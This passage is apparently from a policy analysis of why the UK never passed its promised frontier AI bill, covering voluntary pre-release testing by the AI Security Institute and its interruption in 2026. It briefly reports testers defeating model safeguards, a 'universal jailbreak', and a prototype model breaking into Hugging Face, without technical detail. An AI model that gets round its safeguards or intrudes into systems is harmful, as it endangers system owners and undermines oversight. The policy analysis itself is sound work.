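HSE might have slightly wider authority on paper. The 1974 Act also requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks their work creates, so a lawyer could argue that an AI company with staff in London owes this duty to the public. HSE does not describe its role that way, and the duty would not require the company to get permission before releasing a model.

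Sector regulators also had little reason to ask for power over models. In its 2023 reply, ONR opposed a new legal duty to consider the principles because it already had a strong mandate to regulate AI in its own sector. It answered only the questions related to its regulatory experience and left those on general-purpose models blank. This was reasonable for a nuclear regulator, but even if every regulator had adequate powers in its own sector, there could still be nobody responsible for the models themselves.

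Regulators have since gained experience with AI. ONR and the Environment Agency ran a "regulatory sandbox", in which regulators and industry examine a new technology before wider use, and experts wrote outline safety cases for two possible nuclear applications. ONR (2026) reported on a second, seven-month project, covering computer vision and data classification. HSE plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. A future AI regulator could learn from this work how to judge a system in a known setting, but much less about how to judge a model that people can use for almost anything.

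### Rishi Sunak's case for waiting

In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak accepted much of the case for regulating frontier AI. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme cases, humanity might lose control of it. He said that developers should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

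Rishi Sunak chose "not to rush to regulate". He argued that Britain should presume in favour of innovation, and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would first set up the AI Safety Institute to learn more, and developers would voluntarily give it access to their models.

Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher on AI and ethics, called Sunak's view of what is known about AI "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023). He pointed to years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. His criticism is more convincing about familiar harms such as discrimination than about future models whose abilities nobody had tested.

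However little researchers knew about AI models, their ignorance was a poor reason to make the Institute's access voluntary, though it was a good reason to create the Institute. Safety case laws make the company explain its own technology, partly because the regulator knows less about it. Parliament could also have required developers to give the Institute access without deciding in advance which models were safe.

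Sunak was right that an early law might have aimed at the wrong thing, as the Hugging Face break-in later suggested. But his argument weakens over time, because each year of testing gives the government more of the knowledge it said it lacked.

### Nine practices that nobody had to follow

The day after the speech, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It describes nine practices for frontier developers, including outside testing, protection of model weights, monitoring for misuse and checks on training data. Unlike the white paper, it deals directly with models and the companies that make them.

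One of the practices, "responsible capability scaling", resembles a permissioning regime without a regulator. The developer would assess a model's risks before developing and deploying it, and set limits on the risk it would accept. It would decide in advance what precautions each limit required, and prepare to pause if they were not in place. The limits should be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. The developer would tell the government when a model reached a limit, and again before deployment.

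Officials suggested that a developer might accept a remaining risk only if it was "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, a company that refuses a precaution may have to justify itself to an inspector or a court, but under this suggestion the developer would decide for itself whether a precaution cost too much. The government called its list of practices a "potential menu" and did not require any combination of them.

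### What ministers conceded in February 2024

Just over three months later, ministers accepted that regulating uses might not be enough. In the UK government's response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), they kept the use-based approach for most AI but said it could miss significant risks from the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers had the least clear legal responsibilities.

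The government gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. A British company built the tool using a foreign developer's model, which was trained on biased employment records. If a rejected applicant claims discrimination, equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it had no part in training the model and cannot correct it.

Ministers now expected every country to need binding rules eventually. They were considering duties for the small number of companies developing the most capable models, and the options included licences and permits before release. To decide which models to cover, they proposed combining the computing power used in training with tests of dangerous abilities. Before legislating, however, they would have to conclude that:

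- existing precautions were no longer adequate;
- they had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- they could not be confident that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary commitments effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- binding rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

These are sensible questions to ask before passing any law, but it would be hard to meet all five conditions. If each had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 17%. In practice they overlap, since a company that broke its promises would also make existing precautions look inadequate. Ministers set no deadline for deciding, and nobody outside government had the job of checking.

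The conditions also shift the burden of proof to the government. The older safety laws put it on the operator, but under the 2024 policy a developer could release its model unless the government had already made the case for a law.

The white paper's decision to regulate uses rather than models helps explain why no regulator was responsible for models in 2023. But it cannot explain why Labour's promise of binding rules lapsed, because ministers had conceded the approach's main weakness in their consultation response before Labour made that promise.

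### The critics and the government's answers

The government received 409 written responses to its consultation. Most of those who commented on the proposed legal duty for regulators supported it, and some respondents doubted that anyone could enforce the principles without a basis in statute. Others warned that rushing the duty could disrupt innovation. Ministers replied that they needed flexibility while the system was new and would keep the duty under review.

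Most respondents to a question about legal responsibility did not think existing law would divide it fairly among the companies that make, adapt and use AI, but they disagreed about who should be liable. Ministers accepted that there was a problem and said they were focusing first on the most capable models.

Half of those who commented on the overall balance thought the government had got it right, while some others complained that it put innovation and growth ahead of safety. Ministers cited the Institute's work and promised to adapt as new risks appeared. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, noted that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the approach. Their support is weak evidence that the approach was adequate, since it placed no new legal duties on them.

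Regulators asked for more expertise, and ministers announced £10 million to help them develop skills and tools for AI. By comparison, the government had planned to spend £35 million on offshore safety regulation in 1994/95 alone. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the AI money came on top of the regulators' ordinary budgets and did not have to pay for a new inspectorate.

Some respondents wanted an AI law and a new regulator to enforce it. In their response, ministers said existing regulators were best placed to analyse risks and enforce the rules "within their areas of expertise". That approach works well for AI used in a hospital or at a nuclear site, but ministers acknowledged in the same response that general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any regulator's remit.

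## The frontier AI bill that was promised and not introduced

Labour campaigned in the July 2024 election on a promise to regulate the developers that the white paper had left unregulated. It won a majority of more than 150 seats, enough to pass a bill over the objections of every other party in the Commons, but ministers never introduced one. The bill they described in public would have required developers to accept testing and share the results, but not to wait for a regulator's permission.

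### What Labour promised

The words "binding regulation" come from *Kickstart economic growth*, a chapter of Labour's manifesto. Labour put them in the same sentence as a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, just after proposing a new office to help regulators speed up approvals. In the same chapter, it promised to remove planning barriers to data centres.

On 17 July 2024 the King told Parliament that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (Prime Minister's Office, 2024), includes the names of planned bills in square brackets, such as one to create a football regulator, but has no bill name after the sentence on AI.

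The government's briefing notes did not explain the requirements either, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. The best guide was a plan that Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had described in February 2024. Under that plan, developers would have to tell the government if they planned a model above a certain level of capability, test it for safety under independent oversight, and share the test data.

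The idea may predate the Labour government. In *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*, Taylor Wessing mentioned persistent rumours that the Conservatives had been working on a law to make developers' voluntary commitments compulsory.

In office, Kyle reassured technology firms that he would not let the legislation become a "Christmas tree bill", to which politicians attach many loosely related measures, Computing reported. According to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the bill was meant to make the existing voluntary commitments legally binding and to turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

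Kyle confirmed both aims in November 2024. According to Tech Monitor, he told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreements were working but that the leading developers needed a binding version. He said he would legislate the following year. On 21 November a minister repeated the commitment in the Lords and said the law would put the Institute "on a statutory footing". Existing regulators would keep handling AI in their own sectors, according to the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

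### Why it was not a licensing scheme

According to *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024), Kyle told MPs in early December 2024 that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing once the voluntary arrangements became law. He was therefore probably not planning a permissioning regime, since a duty to wait for permission would have been much stricter than any condition the developers had accepted.

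| Proposal | What the developer would have to do | Could the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the government about plans for a very capable model | Kyle described no such power |
| Testing | Run safety tests under independent oversight | Kyle described no such power |
| Disclosure | Share the test data with the government | Kyle described no such power |
| Binding commitments | Keep the promises it had already made voluntarily | Perhaps, if it broke its own limits |
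| Statutory Institute | Nothing | Only if Parliament also gave the Institute that power |

A developer could meet every duty in Kyle's February plan by telling the government that it was planning a powerful model, testing the model with an independent observer present, and sending in the results. It could then release the model even if the results showed that it could break into a bank's computers. An oil company that sent in an equally alarming safety case could not start production until the regulator had accepted a better one.

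If Parliament had written into law the Seoul promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model, a company that knowingly crossed its own risk threshold could have faced a penalty. But the company would still have chosen the threshold and how to measure the risk, unless the law gave those decisions to someone else.

If Parliament had passed even this modest law in 2025, the developers that later weakened their promises to pause might have had to justify doing so to the Institute or ask Parliament to amend the law.

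Putting the Institute on a statutory footing would have protected it more than it constrained developers. The Climate Change Committee, which advises on carbon targets, has been a statutory body since 2008, but it cannot give orders to companies. Ministers cannot abolish or redirect a statutory body without going back to Parliament. The Institute had no such protection when ministers changed its name and emphasis in February 2025.

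Labour's plan was in one respect more cautious about regulation than the previous government's thinking, since the Conservatives had at least considered licences and permits before release.

### How the bill slipped

Kyle's promise to legislate in 2025 was already a delay. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had hoped to publish a short bill before Christmas 2024 but now did not expect it before the summer. The bill was to require companies to hand over their models for the Institute to test. Labour sources told the paper that ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. One said there were still no firm proposals for its contents. The government said it remained committed to the bill and was refining it.

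The next obstacle was copyright. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly. Developers were not satisfied either, and OpenAI asked for a broad exception with no opt-out. During the first half of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended a separate data bill to make developers disclose which works they had used. The Commons removed the amendments each time, and the bill became law in June without them.

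That month the Guardian reported that Kyle had decided on a "comprehensive" AI bill, covering copyright as well as safety, for the next parliamentary session. He had previously told the industry he wanted a narrow bill, and the change delayed legislation by at least a year.

Ministers still said a law was coming. When an MP asked whether the government would make pre-release testing compulsory, the technology minister Feryal Clark answered on 8 July 2025 that it would "bring forward AI legislation" and deliver on the manifesto. She gave no date for the bill and did not directly answer the question about testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

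Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported a YouGov poll in which 90% of people supported requiring companies to get approval before training frontier models, a stricter rule than anything Labour had proposed. By December, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had called for binding rules on the most powerful systems, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025). Neither public opinion nor Parliament blocked a bill, though poll respondents can support a measure without caring enough to change their vote over it.

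Kyle had planned his wider bill for the session of Parliament that opened in 2026, but ministers still did not introduce it.

### The power that Parliament did pass

Ministers did take one new power over AI. On 2 March 2026 they proposed an addition to a crime bill already in the Lords, which became section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The section lets ministers rewrite parts of the Online Safety Act 2023 by regulations, which both Houses must approve.

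The Online Safety Act makes internet companies deal with illegal content on their services. It covers a chatbot that searches the live internet or lets users share content with each other, but it can miss one that answers only from its own model. *Delegated powers memorandum* (Home Office, Ministry of Justice and technology department, 2026) explained that ministers wanted to close this gap without waiting for another suitable bill. They could not yet put detailed duties in the Act because they had not finished consulting and gathering evidence.

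The purposes of the power are to reduce the risk to people in Britain from illegal AI-generated content and the risk from the use of AI services to commit or assist certain serious crimes. Ministers can use it to give chatbot companies duties like those of social media companies and search engines, and to let Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information and impose fines.

Some of those duties resemble the weakest kind of safety case law. A social media company must produce a written assessment of the risk of illegal content on its service, and another before it significantly changes the service's design. Ministers could require the same of a company about to put a new model behind its chatbot. The company would not need Ofcom's approval to go ahead, and the assessment would cover only illegal content and crime.

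The power applies to internet services, so it probably does not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. It would therefore have been little use against the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. The three departments wrote that the power would not be "a major departure" from the existing approach to online safety.

Ministers must either publish a draft of the regulations by 31 December 2026 or report to Parliament on their progress by that date, but Parliament set no such deadline for the frontier AI bill.

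The regulations can also cover services based abroad if people in Britain can use them and there are reasonable grounds to think they pose a material risk of significant harm here. Such rules may be difficult to enforce, but ministers still asked Parliament for the power in March 2026, which counts against any claim that they thought they could not legislate for American AI companies.

### Lord Holmes's alternative

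Members of either House can introduce their own bills. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced one on AI in November 2023. It passed the Lords but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he introduced it again in March 2025. A bill of this kind rarely becomes law unless the government gives it time in the Commons.

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024* (2024) reproduces the earlier version. That version would have required ministers to create an AI Authority to ensure existing regulators took account of AI and approached it consistently. Companies that trained models would have had to give the authority a record of the data and copyrighted works they used, and companies developing or using AI would have had to let accredited auditors examine their systems.

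Holmes's bill was broader than Kyle's, since it applied to ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers, but it did not require models to be licensed either. It shows that a bill could cover both AI oversight and copyright without taking years to draft. Defending it against both the developers and the creative industries would have been harder than drafting it, and Holmes never had to do that as a minister.

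### From Starmer to Burnham

The promise had weakened before Keir Starmer left office. On 8 July 2026, exactly a year after Clark had told MPs that legislation would come, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament only that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that he pointed out the Institute already had access to recent frontier models before release. The plan to make pre-release testing compulsory had lapsed, though ministers had not formally withdrawn it.

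Andy Burnham became prime minister later that month and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which would have written the bill. His cabinet had no technology secretary. Science and innovation moved into an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*.

Howse and Figueiredo (2026), in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*, reported that three other departments had taken over the ministry's work. Critics expected legislation to stall. Supporters answered that the new structure could eventually join up technology policy across government. AI policy did move closer to the prime minister, and Narayan got a seat in the cabinet, although Khan recalled Burnham saying he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister.

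The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned in the Lords that a reorganisation like this would take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI" (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Koopman's (2026) *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the former department had still not been reassigned.

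Narayan's public comments that summer and autumn were mixed. In August, as reports spread that Britain might regulate after all, he said the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. At the Labour conference in late September, he told journalists that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). But Breese reported that he also declined there to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". MPs proposed a regulator in November, and in December Reynolds ruled out a law requiring independent tests.

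### Growth and the companies

Ministers increasingly presented AI as a source of economic growth. In October 2025 the technology department announced "AI Growth Labs", where companies could try out AI under relaxed rules, and promised to "cut bureaucracy" (*New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*). In *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall (2026) called AI "the engine of economic power and of hard power" and said Britain was in a race. The government also wanted investment from some of the companies the bill would have bound.

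But Labour had promised regulation in its manifesto's chapter on growth, so it did not originally see a conflict between the two. Kyle's bill would also have put little new burden on developers, because it would mostly have required what they had already agreed to do. The growth explanation is more plausible if companies saw a modest law as the start of something stricter. That worry would have been reasonable, since Parliament often tightens a regime once it exists, and ministers did so with railway safety cases in 2000.

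Starmer had said that growth would depend partly on AI, whereas Burnham gave priority to the cost of living, devolution and social care, according to Tech Policy Press' *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Burnham still did not revive the bill, which is some evidence that Starmer's growth policy was not the only obstacle.

Kyle's assurances that the bill would be narrow and no stricter than existing practice suggest that he wanted to keep the developers' support. They are evidence that companies influenced how far the bill would go, but not that companies stopped it. A developer already doing the tests might have welcomed a law that made its competitors do them too.

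### Washington

The American explanation fits the dates best. Kyle was still promising a bill in December 2024, after Trump had won the election but before he took office. By February the bill had been delayed, and Labour sources cited the new administration as a reason. That month Britain also joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, though the British government gave its own reasons.

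The pressure seems to have continued. Ahmed mentions reports that the White House had warned members of the G20 against regulating AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

A wish to avoid a quarrel with Trump probably explains much of the first delay, but the evidence comes from anonymous sources, who may have preferred blaming Washington to admitting that the bill was not ready. Two later events fit this explanation less well, though neither is decisive. Clark was still promising legislation six months into Trump's term, but in a written answer with no date, which commits a minister to very little. In March 2026 ministers asked for a power to regulate American chatbots, but a rule against illegal content is easier to defend in Washington than compulsory testing of America's most valuable models.

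### Copyright

Copyright better explains why the bill was delayed again in mid-2025. After the fight over the data bill, ministers could expect peers to attach the same copyright amendments to any law that placed duties on AI developers. A short safety bill might then have accumulated the unrelated provisions that Kyle wanted to avoid.

Ministers could have drafted a bill narrowly about testing, which would have given peers less room to amend it, since parliamentary rules generally require amendments to be relevant to the bill. They could also have accepted a duty to disclose training data. Instead, they combined the two subjects, so the safety measures had to wait for a settlement between the technology and creative industries.

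By October 2026 Narayan was using copyright to argue against legislating. He told the conference that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence anyway. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks being sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

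Narayan's argument also does not cover the models that British people use, most of which are trained abroad. In the main British case on the subject, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training on its photographs, because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. Copyright law gives the state no power to test a model trained abroad and sold in Britain.

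### Departments and ministers

The technology department had existed for two years after the manifesto without producing a bill, so its abolition cannot explain why there wasn't one. The abolition may explain the government's slow response to the incidents of summer 2026, because the officials who knew most about AI regulation were changing departments just as the case for a law was getting stronger.

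Changes of leadership don't fully explain the missing bill either. It had slipped twice before Kendall replaced Kyle, and Narayan had stopped promising one before Burnham replaced Starmer. The new ministers did make the promise easier to drop, since neither Kendall nor Burnham had made it personally.

The turnover of ministers would have mattered less if somebody had worked out what the law should say. Each new minister responsible for frontier AI inherited only a sentence from a manifesto and two aims from a speech. By contrast, the Automated Vehicles Act was already a finished statute, built on the Law Commissions' work, when the government changed, so Labour ministers only had to implement it.

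## Voluntary access to models before release

Peter Kyle's planned bill would mainly have required developers to let the Institute test their models before release, which they already did by agreement. Ministers may have dropped the bill because the agreement seemed sufficient, or because they feared that a law would damage it. In September 2026 the agreement failed for several weeks, which makes both explanations easier to test.

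### What the Institute can and cannot demand

Voluntary access is a developer's agreement, not required by law, to let the Institute test a model before release. People also use "access" for other things. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers. A developer can give a model to security firms and withhold it from a government, as Anthropic did in 2026.

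Inspectors from HSE and ONR do not depend on a company's goodwill:

| | HSE or ONR inspector | The Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Can enter the site | Has no right to enter a developer's offices or data centres |
| Documents | Can demand them | Sees what the developer chooses to share |
| Timing | Offshore, the operator must send its safety case six months before production and wait for acceptance | The developer decides when testing starts, and can release the model before it ends |
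| Publication | Can publish enforcement notices without the company's consent | Can publish research, within any confidentiality terms it has agreed |
| Power to stop | Can prohibit dangerous work | Can only advise |

The developer's control over timing may matter most. Suppose the Institute receives a model ten days before its planned launch, and on the eighth day finds a reliable way round the safeguards against biological weapons. The developer might postpone the launch to fix the flaw, or it might decide that few people would ever find it and launch on time. The Institute could warn ministers, but no AI law lets them order a delay. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had this kind of case in mind when it warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

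The limit on documents also applied to MPs. The nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR published its report with redactions, and the committee asked for the full text. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the redacted material could help other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

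Commons committees can formally call for papers, but they have little practical means of making a company hand them over.

### From Bletchley to regular testing

Rishi Sunak's government set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. On the summit's last day, Sunak announced that governments and leading developers would work together to test new models before release.

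Some MPs took this as a firm promise. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, described it as "an agreement that developers would submit new models" to the Institute, according to Rowe. But the published summary, while giving governments a part in testing, did not clearly commit any company to hand over any particular model, and it contained no deadline or penalty.

Developers were slow to cooperate. In April 2024 Politico reported that several had not yet let the Institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the outlet that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate body in every country.

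A month later Greg Clark's committee urged the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models. Ministers could have done this without a new law, though the threat would have worked only on companies that cared about their reputation in Britain. At about the same time, the Institute published test results for five models already on the market, identifying them only by colour. That protected its relationships with the developers, but readers could not tell which company had the weakest safeguards.

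Testing before release then became normal for the leading American developers. The Institute now has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's October speech. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, several of which use the Institute's free testing software.

### What the tests changed

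In autumn 2024 the Institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and routinely got round its built-in safeguards. Anthropic released the model in October, and the two institutes published their results in November. Finding the weaknesses in its safeguards was useful, but other models had similar ones at the time, so it gave Anthropic little reason to hold the model back.

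Testing had a clearer effect in 2025. That September, Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The company redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that technique, but the finding did not change its decision to release the product.

The Institute has also used its tests to measure how fast AI is advancing across the whole field. In May 2026 it found that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, as Narayan told MPs. At that rate, if a model could complete one-hour tasks at the end of 2024, its successor could complete tasks of about ten hours by the spring of 2026. The most recent models were improving even faster. The finding gave ministers an early warning that a safety inspector's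 report on one company might not have given them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the former technology department's annual report, write that the Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. The total does not show how serious they were, or how many the developers would have found on their own. The best-known successes are also ones that a company was willing to describe. If a developer released a model against the Institute's advice, the public might never hear about it.

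### How Washington became involved

Until 2026 the main threat to the arrangement was that a developer might lose interest. The US government then began to take more control over who could use American models.

In May the US Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a ban that proved temporary. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for a British exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

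Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), relying on one unnamed source, called this the first such request to an American AI company. By August, CNBC was reporting that organisations needed White House approval for early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

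American officials were therefore influencing releases without a licensing law like the British ones. They could do so partly because the developers are American, and because a company that refuses a request knows an export ban may follow, which British officials cannot threaten.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners in a cybersecurity programme could use. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that the Financial Times reported a week after the launch that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the Institute, despite giving access to similar American organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, noted that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed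 the Institute.

Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in Britain feared only Washington would end up reviewing frontier AI. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to MPs that the Institute had not had access to the model.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the Institute until US agencies had tested them. Kelly understood the request to cover the models launched that week (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026), but neither company confirmed this.

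*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior US official told Politico the government wanted to secure American systems before other countries received the models. This is a reasonable aim, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous to people who have not yet fixed theirs. But Britain also has systems to fix, and if a developer releases a model as soon as the American review ends, the Institute cannot test it before attackers can use it.

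The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind after Narayan lobbied it. The next day Narayan said the Institute would keep its early access, and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that the Institute could test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he replied that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

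Some of this story has much firmer support than the rest:

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations | Anthropic's launch announcement | Documented |
| The Institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release | The Institute's director | Documented |
| The White House asked to test new models first | Unnamed US and British officials | Reported, with no public comment from the White House or the companies |
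| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Nobody on the record | Plausible inference |
| Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models launched without British tests | Press reports based on unnamed sources | Reported |
| The Institute's early access would continue | Narayan | Documented as a ministerial assurance, not a legal right |
| Narayan's lobbying changed the White House's mind | The Telegraph | Reported |

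Anthropic's announcement contains a clue to its reasons. The company wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access. If the White House was already approving the list of partners, Anthropic may not have felt free to add a foreign government body. "Declined to submit" could then mean that the company was obeying its own government or that it was avoiding scrutiny.

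Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the first report, so the disruption probably lasted about six weeks.

By December the government was describing the arrangement as normal again. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written parliamentary exchange that the Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026).

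### Access as a substitute for a law

Ministers had some good reasons to think voluntary access was enough. The Institute could change its tests whenever models changed, without waiting for Parliament. A developer may also tell an adviser about a weakness that it would hide from an inspector with the power to prosecute. Olson argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (May 2026) that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. Narayan also pointed to the Institute's access when he backed away from the promised law that July.

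In his October comparison with the factory inspectors of 1833, Narayan argued that earlier laws to protect factory children had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. He is right that expertise has to accompany a law, but the Act that created the inspectors also gave them the right to enter factories without the mill owners' permission.

Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, answers that people who see the Institute as a substitute for regulation misunderstand its job, which is to understand dangerous abilities and advise the government. It cannot make a company engage with it, and it has no power to respond if it finds a serious risk.

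Voluntary access could at most replace a duty to allow testing, so it cannot explain why companies have no duty to write a safety case. An agreement about testing before release may also not cover models that a company uses only internally.

The 2026 episode weakened the claim that the Institute had reliable access, because the arrangement failed even though neither Britain nor the Institute had provoked it. Supporters of the arrangement can reply that the failure was brief and affected only a few models, and that diplomacy repaired it faster than Parliament could have passed a bill.

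They can also doubt whether a law would have worked better. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so a law requiring a test before release in Britain would not have applied to it. Such a law could have covered Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models if the companies wanted to sell them in Britain. Ministers would then have had to decide whether to keep the models off the British market until the Institute had tested them.

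If ministers had dropped the bill only because access was working, we would expect them to have reconsidered it when access stopped. There are slight signs that they did. On 22 September MPs prepared to ask the companies whether pre-release testing should be "legally mandatory", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The next day, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But access returned before it was clear what ministers would do without it.

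Ministers knew by December that the White House could interrupt the Institute's access, but still rejected compulsory independent tests. Confidence in voluntary access therefore probably helped them delay in 2025 and early 2026, but it is a poor explanation for their refusal at the end of the year.

### Access as an obstacle to a law

A more critical explanation is that ministers wanted a law but feared losing the access they had. A bill can take a year to pass, and if a developer stopped cooperating when ministers published it, the Institute would have neither the developer's goodwill nor legal powers during that year. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the Institute in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

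In 2025 the government also signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not legally binding and covered the use of AI in public services as well as safety research. A minister negotiating this kind of partnership with a company has a reason not to threaten it with fines.

It is difficult to show that this fear stopped the bill. Kyle announced in November 2024 that he would make the testing agreements binding, and the leading developers kept cooperating with the Institute. His successor could have seen that the announcement had done no visible harm. Anthropic has since moved closer to supporting regulation. White told MPs that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed principles for AI safety legislation. However, a company that favours a law in general may still oppose a particular British one.

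The fear makes more sense if it is about Washington. In 2026 the White House, not an offended developer, reportedly interrupted the Institute's access, and Narayan needed the White House's cooperation to restore it. A minister who had just negotiated the return of early testing would not want to introduce a bill that American officials might treat as an attack on American companies. This could help explain the caution of late 2026, but not the first delays in 2024, which came long before the White House made its request. Labour sources were already worried about Trump in 2024, but for other reasons.

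The episode also gives ministers a reason to legislate. When the White House asked developers to hold models back, they could agree without breaking any British law. If British law had required developers to share models with the Institute before selling them in Britain, they could have cited that duty to American officials. That might be enough to defeat an informal request, but under an export ban like the one in June, a developer would still have to obey American law and keep the model out of Britain.

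## The 2025 change from safety to security and the 2026 cyber clause

In October 2026, ministers did propose a law on AI agents as part of a cyber security bill, a week after Narayan announced that the Institute would keep its early access to American models. According to the security explanation, the choice of a cyber security bill goes back to February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute and began to treat frontier AI mainly as a matter of crime and national security, moving away from the tradition that had produced safety cases.

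### An accident and an attack

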